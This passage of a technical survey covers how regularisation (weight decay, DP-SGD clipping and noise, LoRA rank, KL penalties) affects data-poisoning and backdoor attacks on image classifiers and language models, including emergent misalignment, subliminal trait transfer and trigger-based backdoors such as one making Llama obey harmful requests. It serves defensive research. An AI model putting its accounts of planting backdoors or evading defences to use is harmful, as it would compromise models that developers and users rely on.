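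### Weight decay when many clients train one model

In federated learning, a server sends a model to many clients, each client trains it on private data, and the server averages the changes they send back. A malicious client controls its own training as well as its data. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) asked how much the honest clients' ordinary training settings affect a backdoor.

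Lachnit and Karame ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network and 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. The server picked 10 clients in each round. The attack began after 1,000 clean rounds and lasted 200, followed by 4,000 rounds of honest training. They measured the trigger's success rate during the attack and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack that its success rate still exceeded 50%. They tested four recent attacks and let the attacker adjust the matching setting on the malicious clients. The table shows how the best result available to the attacker changed.

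| Change by honest clients | Measure | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | Success during attack, points | −1.8 | −4.7 | −14.5 | −9.9 |
| | Lifespan | −96% | −70% | −100% | −62% |
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | Success during attack, points | −4.3 | −51.8 | −41.3 | −32.3 |
| | Lifespan | −87% | −100% | −97% | −100% |
| Local epochs from 2 to 20 | Success during attack, points | −13.0 | −62.2 | −35.5 | −27.3 |
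| | Lifespan | Over −91% | Over −91% | Over −91% | Over −91% |

Weight decay does little while the attack is under way, but it makes the backdoor fade much sooner afterwards. A regression over all the runs also found no significant effect on success during the attack and a clear effect on lifespan. Clean accuracy fell by at most 6.2 points under the FCBA attack and 2.4 points under the others. The backdoor probably fades because weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and training on clean data restores the weights used for that data but not those that serve only the trigger.

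That benefit requires training to continue without the poisoned examples. When a developer trains one model on one poisoned dataset, the planted examples stay in the data until the last epoch and keep reinforcing the backdoor. The persistence results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, though they may apply when a developer later continues training on clean data.

Longer training strengthened the backdoor in the CIFAR experiments above, but more local epochs weakened it in the federated experiments. Extra epochs in ordinary training repeat the honest and poisoned examples equally, whereas extra epochs by honest clients in federated learning enlarge only those clients' changes to the shared model, which then outweigh the malicious ones.

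Lachnit and Karame searched for settings that work against all four attacks and recommend a learning rate of 0.15, ten local epochs, batches of 32 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Most earlier papers already used that weight decay, so the improvement comes from the other settings. With these settings and a server-side filter, the lifespan of the strongest attack, A3FL, fell from 994 rounds to 8. It still succeeded 73% of the time while it was running, down from 95% under the original settings, even though the attacker had retuned every malicious setting in response.

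### Clipping each example's gradient

Weight decay and gradient penalties limit a poisoned point indirectly. A more direct method is to limit how hard each example can pull at each training step. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, does this with two changes to ordinary training. It computes the gradient gᵢ of every example in a batch separately and shortens any that are longer than a limit C. It then adds random noise to their sum:

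$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

B is the batch size and η is the step size. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σC in each coordinate.

If clean gradients have length 1 and a poisoned one has length 50, the poisoned example influences the update as much as 50 clean ones. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of C = 1 reduces its influence to that of one clean example. The stability bound relies on the bounded slope of the hinge or logistic loss, and clipping gives a deep network the same property with any loss.

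Clipping alone doesn't limit how much the final model changes. A small change early in training can lead to a different minimum, which changes the gradients of the clean examples too. The noise addresses this by making training random, so that two datasets differing in one example produce nearly the same distribution of models.

### What the noise guarantees

Differential privacy makes "nearly the same" precise. Suppose two training sets differ in one example. A learner is private with budget ε_DP if no outcome of training is more than e^ε_DP times as likely with one set as with the other. A smaller budget means more noise and more privacy. (Privacy papers write the budget as plain ε, which here stands for the poison fraction.)

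Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a guarantee against poisoning. An attacker who changes m examples can get there one example at a time, and each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε_DP. So for any outcome the attacker wants,

$$P_{\text{poisoned}} \le e^{m\,\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}\, P_{\text{clean}}$$

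The result holds without assuming convexity, and even if the attacker knows the whole dataset and everything about the learner except the random draw of the noise. To make an outcome τ times as likely, the attacker must change at least ln τ / ε_DP examples.

The guarantee weakens exponentially as m grows. Suppose a model trained on clean data would misclassify the attacker's target 1% of the time.

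| Examples changed | Highest possible chance, ε_DP = 0.1 | Highest possible chance, ε_DP = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.7% | No limit |
| 30 | 20% | No limit |
| 50 | No limit | No limit |

With a privacy budget of 1, which many privacy researchers would consider strict, five poisoned examples are enough to make the guarantee meaningless, even in a dataset of millions. DP-SGD gives a slightly weaker form of privacy that allows a small additional probability δ, and this addition also grows with m, the number of poisoned examples.

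Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private versions of logistic and ridge regression, both of which used an L2 penalty as well as noise. The attacks grew stronger as they poisoned more examples or loosened the privacy budget. On a dataset of 1,598 wines, changing 100 examples substantially raised the predicted quality of a very poor wine. The attacks still achieved much less than the theory allows. Either private learners are safer than the guarantee implies or better attacks exist, and the experiments don't show which.

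The guarantee applies to triggered inputs as well as clean ones, but the developer doesn't know the trigger, so can't check the model's prediction on a triggered input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this by adding noise to the test input as well as during training, and choosing the most likely class over both sources of noise. It then certifies that the prediction will not change if an attacker makes up to a given number of training changes and adds a trigger up to a given size. The paper also tightens the earlier analysis of DP-SGD and demonstrates certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though these still cover only small triggers and a limited number of training changes.

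### Experiments with clipping and noise

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) ran the first broad test of DP-SGD as a practical defence in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They observed that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. They mostly used too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so their results concern the empirical effects of clipping and noise.

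Clipping worked well on simple tasks against a single poisoned example aimed at one target. For logistic regression on shopping records, a clipping limit of 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, with a relative loss of accuracy below 10%. For a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a limit of 2 plus noise stopped the attack. Clipping worked less well on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the success rate from 50% to 21% but also cut the network's accuracy by almost half. A version with noise achieved the same reduction in attack success with a 15% relative loss of accuracy.

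An attacker can get around gradient clipping by planting more examples that each stay within the limit. On the shopping records, lowering the limit from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7% but also cut the model's accuracy by three quarters. Hong and colleagues explain that gradients from clean examples shrink as the model learns, while the noise stays the same size and eventually overwhelms them.

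Clipping also failed against the strongest availability attack that Hong and colleagues tried, which Steinhardt and colleagues had designed. At 40% poison, an unprotected linear model lost 18% of its accuracy and a model with a clipping limit of 2 lost 22%. Against random label flips, a limit of 4 cut the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%. Hong and colleagues call the stronger attack unrealistic because it consists of thousands of copies of three images. A developer could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker could vary the copies slightly. The failure fits the pattern of the Enron experiment, where the harm came from many coordinated points that each had a modest effect.

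In newer tests, protection again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, applied DP-SGD with a privacy budget of 1 to a language model with three billion parameters. This suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned records but not one planted with 3,367, and accuracy fell by less than eight points. The formal guarantee at that budget covers far fewer than 67 records, so the protection in practice went well beyond it.

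The defence also depends on who runs the training. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) examines federated learning in which each client is supposed to clip its own gradients and add its own noise. In its MNIST experiments, the backdoor was much weaker when the malicious clients followed this rule. When they ignored it and the server had no other defence, the trigger worked almost every time.

### Datasets made unlearnable

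Some availability attacks add a faint pattern to every training image and leave the labels correct. If all images of a class share a pattern, the network can learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the rest of the image, and it then fails on clean images. People have proposed using such attacks to stop others from training on their photographs. Bounds that require a small poisoned fraction ε can't help here, because every image is poisoned.

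In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a penalty on outlying weights. They had developed it for a different problem, in which a network trained on one kind of adversarial example becomes defenceless against others. The penalty compares each weight with the average size of the weights in its layer and grows exponentially with the difference. The multiplier is about 0.002 for a difference of 4 times the average and about 55 for a difference of 14 times. Unlike an L2 penalty, it therefore barely penalises ordinary weights.

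The test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with patterns shared within each class. Each pattern could change a pixel's brightness by up to 4, 6 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows accuracy on clean images.

| Largest pixel change | No defence | Adversarial training | Penalty on outlying weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.5% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| 6/255 | 10.1% | 86.9% | 86.5% |
| 8/255 | 9.9% | 86.3% | 46.6% |

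For the two fainter patterns, the penalty matched adversarial training in less than half the time (15.5 minutes versus 36.8). At 8/255, the penalty recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while adversarial training remained effective. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network needs a few unusually large weights to detect a very faint pattern, but can link a stronger one to the label with weights of ordinary size, which the penalty does not affect. An attacker who knows about the penalty could therefore avoid it by making the pattern slightly more visible.

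When each poisoned image had its own pattern instead of sharing one with its class, adding uniform random noise to the images raised clean accuracy from 14% to 94%.

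## Fine-tuning language models with penalties that hold them near their starting point

Most developers start with a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. Ordinary weight decay would erase useful knowledge here because it pulls every weight towards zero. Regularisers for fine-tuning instead pull the model towards its starting point.

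### Measuring the distance from the starting model

The simplest of them penalises the squared distance from the pretrained weights w₀, so that J(w) = ½‖w − w₀‖².

A KL penalty measures the change in the model's outputs. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If the original model gives token t the probability p₀(t) and the fine-tuned model gives it q(t), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

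$$D(p_0\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_0(t)\,\ln\frac{p_0(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions agree and grows when the fine-tuned model assigns low probability to tokens that were likely under the original. The penalty is λ times this divergence, summed or averaged over the training text. Some methods swap p₀ and q in the divergence.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts fine-tuning through a chosen rank, r, instead of a penalty with strength λ. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, W = W₀ + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,192. A low rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not how large it is in each. Most developers use LoRA to save memory, but it also regularises their models,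 even if they didn't choose it for security.

All of these follow Barreno and colleagues' suggestion to take a prior from related data. The prior protects the fine-tuned model only if the starting model is sound. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) examines models whose starting weights already contain a backdoor. Methods that train few parameters mostly preserved the backdoor, while full fine-tuning partly overwrote it. In one case, the trigger worked only 14% of the time after full fine-tuning.

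### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

A model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security holes, sometimes starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data can look fairly innocent.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences that such a company could build into training. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, using rank-32 LoRA. Each run used 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned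 answers with and without a KL penalty of strength 0.1.

| Training data | 7B model, no penalty | 7B model, KL penalty | 32B model, no penalty | 32B model, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 40.8 | 5.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 40.8 | 2.9 |

The penalty removed around nine tenths of the broad misbehaviour, but it also weakened the narrow behaviours that the fine-tuning taught directly. The 7B model's rate of bad answers to medical questions fell from 52% to 36%, and its rate of insecure code from 52% to 26%. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, though a defender might welcome it, because a penalty that doesn't distinguish harmful training from legitimate training will also make it harder for a customer to teach the model a legitimate task.

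They measured this cost on harmless data. In one task the model had to simplify algebra in which the operator symbols had swapped meanings. Without a penalty it learned to answer 30–38% of these problems correctly, and with the penalty it stayed at 0–1%. On questions in Faroese, a language it had probably seen little of, the model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. The third test used reinforcement learning to improve a 3B model's school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a penalty of strength 0.1, but fell to 61% with a penalty of strength 1.

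An alternative was to mix in 5% ordinary examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much worse than the aligned model did. This cut broad misalignment in the 7B model by 94% on average without stopping it from learning the altered algebra. In the 32B model, the KL penalty did better than mixing in examples on three of the four datasets. A penalty on changes in the model's internal activations had almost no effect at any strength up to 1, so the choice of distance measure matters a good deal.

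Most of these figures come from single runs, and emergent misalignment may be less stable than they suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the difference in response lengths explained most of the almost immediate recovery that a few good examples seemed to produce.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer an explanation for the broad effect. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in a single domain, and is more stable. Soligo and colleagues trained a narrowly misaligned model by adding a KL penalty, but the misbehaviour spread after a little further training without the penalty. A developer would therefore have to keep the penalty on throughout training.

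If the broad change is the smaller one, a penalty on distance from w₀ should favour it, while a KL penalty works against it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried to avoid the broad solution by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

### Low rank against triggers and wrong labels

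In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on more conventional poison. They trained BERT-large, an older language model, on six two-way classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative film reviews. For the backdoor, they added a short string of punctuation to some training texts and relabelled them. Rank-8 LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30%. When they flipped labels at random instead, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning did.

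The same trade-off appeared as the rank was changed from 4 to 512, with higher ranks handling flipped labels better and backdoors worse. Their explanation is that a backdoor has to change the model without disturbing its normal behaviour, and a low rank leaves fewer spare directions for that. However, low-rank fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so rank may not account for the whole difference between them.

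### A preference hidden in numbers

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) reported a case in which nearly every regulariser tried strengthened the unwanted behaviour. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. The researchers told a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 phrasings.

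When trained on 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while a rank-1 LoRA student named them 87% of the time. Transfer fell steadily as the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 256, and the same pattern held for owls, dogs and dolphins.

Explicit penalties had the same effect as a low rank. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student never named cats without a penalty, but did so 80% of the time with an L1 penalty on the LoRA factors and 78% of the time with an L2 penalty. Rank-256 students also barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but reached 71% with L1 and 79% with L2.

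LoRA's structure helps explain the surprising L2 result. LoRA multiplies two matrices, B and A, and an L2 penalty on multiplied layers acts like an L1 penalty on their product. For a given change BA, the smallest possible value of (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is λ times the sum of the change's singular values, which are its sizes along its separate directions. The penalty should therefore drive most directions to zero, much as the LASSO drops features. Feng and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with the L2 penalty reducing the effective number of directions in the rank-128 student's change from 37 to 1.4. They applied the penalty as a separate step after each optimiser update, so the algebra is only a guide.

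Two other kinds of data gave similar results. In the first, a teacher model fond of Catholicism answered ordinary instructions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to Catholicism. Rank-2 students based on Google's Gemma-3-4B then named Catholicism in 53% of their answers to questions about it, compared with 26% for rank-256 students and 14% for fully fine-tuned students. An L2 penalty raised the rank-256 figure to 52%. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights raised the figure for full fine-tuning only to 21%.

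The other kind consisted of pairs of answers from existing collections, one preferred and one rejected. Feng and colleagues kept the pairs whose preferred answer became relatively more likely when a model had instructions to love owls. They trained students on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose coefficient β sets the strength of an implicit KL penalty towards the original model. Students barely acquired the preference for owls at β = 0.02. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer, but at 0.64 some or all of that gain disappeared.

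### Why the simple solution can be the bad one

Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern to simplicity. A student can fit the number lists by memorising them, which takes more capacity with every new list, or by making one small change, such as acquiring a preference for cats, that raises the probability of all the lists slightly. Regularisation heavily penalises memorising, so the student learns the preference instead.

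As expected, more data had the same effect. With 500,000 different lists, students of every rank and fully fine-tuned students all acquired the preference. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective, because a student that has memorised them gains little from seeing them again. In low-rank students, the one or two largest directions of the weight change accounted for nearly all of the transfer.

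The best rank seems to depend on how complicated the trait is. Feng and colleagues also tried a teacher with a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all under full fine-tuning. But a compact change isn't strictly necessary, since a fully fine-tuned student with a million lists learned to prefer owls through a change spread over nearly 2,000 directions.

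For each rank, they reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while leaving the student coherent. That is the right choice for measuring what an attack could achieve, but it overstates what an ordinary developer would see. When they instead picked the rate at which the student best predicted unseen number lists, transfer still fell as rank rose for cats and dolphins, while preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank. When all ranks shared one learning rate, the preference barely transferred at the lowest ranks, because they need a higher rate.

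The poison fraction was also 100%, since every list came from the cat-loving teacher. A regulariser favours patterns that fit much of the data with little capacity, and here that pattern was the teacher's bias. With a few poisoned points among thousands of clean ones, the favoured pattern would more likely come from the clean data, and fitting the poison would take extra capacity. When Feng and colleagues replaced some of the answers from a teacher fond of Ronald Reagan with clean ones, the attack weakened at every rank.

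### The same kind of learning under an output penalty

Two months earlier, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) had found that a KL penalty suppresses subliminal learning. The experiments used five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The teacher models had a strong preference for an animal and wrote either number lists or worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The penalty had a strength of 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then declined steadily to zero.

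When students were trained on number lists, the probability that they began an answer with the teacher's animal, averaged over training, rose by 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. On the mathematics data, it rose by 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.9 with it, while the gain in mathematics accuracy hardly changed (23.0 points without the penalty, 22.2 with it).

In a further test, the teacher solved the problems in French and the student answered English questions. The timing of the penalty mattered here.

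| KL penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Strong, then declining | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

A short calculation suggests why this penalty and the weight penalties had opposite effects. Suppose the teacher gives the next token t the probability p_T(t). Training on the teacher's text with a KL penalty of strength λ minimises −Σp_T ln q − λΣp₀ ln q, leaving out a constant, and the best possible q is

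$$q(t) = \frac{p_T(t) + \lambda\, p_0(t)}{1+\lambda}$$

At λ = 1, the student's training target is the average of the teacher's distribution p_T and the original model's distribution p₀, exactly as if half of the training answers came from the original model. This is only approximate for Yanagisawa and colleagues, who smoothed the probabilities first. In the number-list experiments, the teacher is the original model with an instruction to love an animal, so the difference between p_T and p₀ is almost entirely the bias. The KL penalty acts directly on that difference, whereas a limit on rank or weight size still allows the student to learn the bias if the required change to the weights is compact.

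DPO's β fits between the two. As β rose from 0.04 to 0.16, the student also got better at ranking pairs it had not seen, which suggests the stronger penalty was mainly preventing it from memorising individual pairs. At 0.64 it ranked pairs better still but wrote about owls less, so the penalty was probably reducing the bias itself. The studies also differ in method. Yanagisawa and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, and an attacker who could raise it might recover some of the transfer.

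### Counting documents instead of percentages

The convex stability bound depends on the poison fraction m/n, so a fixed number of poisoned points should matter less as the dataset grows. Language models do not seem to behave that way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens, using more text for the larger models. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

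The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already indicated noticeably broken text.

Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the extra clean text, but the result also held when Souly and colleagues kept the model fixed. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones. Further training on clean data alone weakened a backdoor, but slowly.

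This is consistent with the bound, which is an upper limit for convex losses, but it means a developer can't count on a growing dataset to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues did not vary the regularisation, so their experiments don't show whether a stronger penalty would raise the number of documents an attacker needs.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Diluting poisoned data with clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users, the student answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

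Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the reason. Twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

The effect seen with number lists also appeared in a small image classifier trained on 500 handwritten digits between 0 and 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7. The classifier labelled 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

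Clarke and colleagues explain this with a ridge regression that has two weights. One, u, ties the trait (answering in German) to the task of continuing number lists, and the other, v, ties it to the name Michael. The n_p poisoned examples contain both the task and the name. The n_c clean ones contain only the task and don't show the trait. When the clean lists are of exactly the same kind as the poisoned ones, training minimises

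$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a+n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

The penalty contributes a and c. It acts like a examples of the task without the trait and c examples of the name without the trait. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task affects far more of the model's input than a single name does, so a smaller weight on it is enough. Setting the slopes to zero gives

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+n_c)}$$

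With no clean data, the model associates nearly all of the trait with the task, so a chat that mentions Michael but no number lists shows no sign of it. Clean lists rule out the task as an explanation for the trait, leaving only the name. The table gives v for 5,000 poisoned examples. The middle column uses Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500. The other two columns scale both constants to show a weaker and a stronger penalty.

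| Clean examples | Penalty ten times weaker | a = 50, c = 1,500 | Penalty ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Without clean data, the strength of the penalty makes almost no difference, because v depends mainly on the ratio of a to c, but a stronger penalty suppresses the backdoor when there are clean data. This simplified model doesn't account for, for instance, why 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones were enough to teach Gemma-3-4B the backdoor.

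It does help reconcile the findings on dilution. As n_c grows, v approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share, as Souly and colleagues found. Their data already contained many contrasting examples. Ordinary documents show text continuing normally without the trigger, and in the fine-tuning runs each poisoned request had a counterpart without the trigger that the model refused. This limit assumes c is a fixed number of examples, which corresponds to a fixed λ on the summed loss. With a fixed λ on the average loss, c would grow with the dataset and dilution would help again.

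The Reagan experiment by Feng and colleagues had no trigger. The clean and poisoned answers responded to the same kind of prompt, so the trait could attach only to the task. The trait's weight is then n_p/(n_p + n_c + a), which falls with each clean example. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their lists, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

By the same reasoning, a KL penalty could make the backdoor sharper if it is computed on a separate set of clean prompts, where it works more like the clean lists. A penalty computed on the poisoned prompts opposes the backdoor, because it works like extra clean answers to prompts that contain the trigger. Both are predictions from the ridge model, not experimental results.

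### What counts as a cheap change

A penalty discourages the changes it weights heavily, so training fits the data mainly through changes that incur little penalty. Poison that is an exception to a pattern in the clean data, such as a trigger that needs extra directions in the weights, tends to incur a large penalty, and restricting the update to a low rank helps defend against it. A general preference that makes every training example slightly more likely incurs only a small penalty, so the same low-rank restriction spreads it.

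Whether a penalty stops a poisoning attack depends as much on how it measures distance from the starting model as on what the poison teaches. General misalignment seems to be a small change in the weights but a large one in the outputs, which is presumably why a KL penalty, which measures change in the outputs, can stop it. The size of the penalty also depends on what the starting model already does. Under a KL penalty, it was practically impossible to teach a model a new meaning for the plus sign, but easy to teach it Faroese. An attack that only shifts tone or opinion may incur very little penalty, because the original model could already produce such outputs if asked.

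Tests of suspect data therefore have to use the same settings and data mixture as the final training run. An auditor who fully fine-tunes a model on the 25,800 number lists would find almost no preference for cats, and one who trains on Michael's 5,000 lists alone would find no German.
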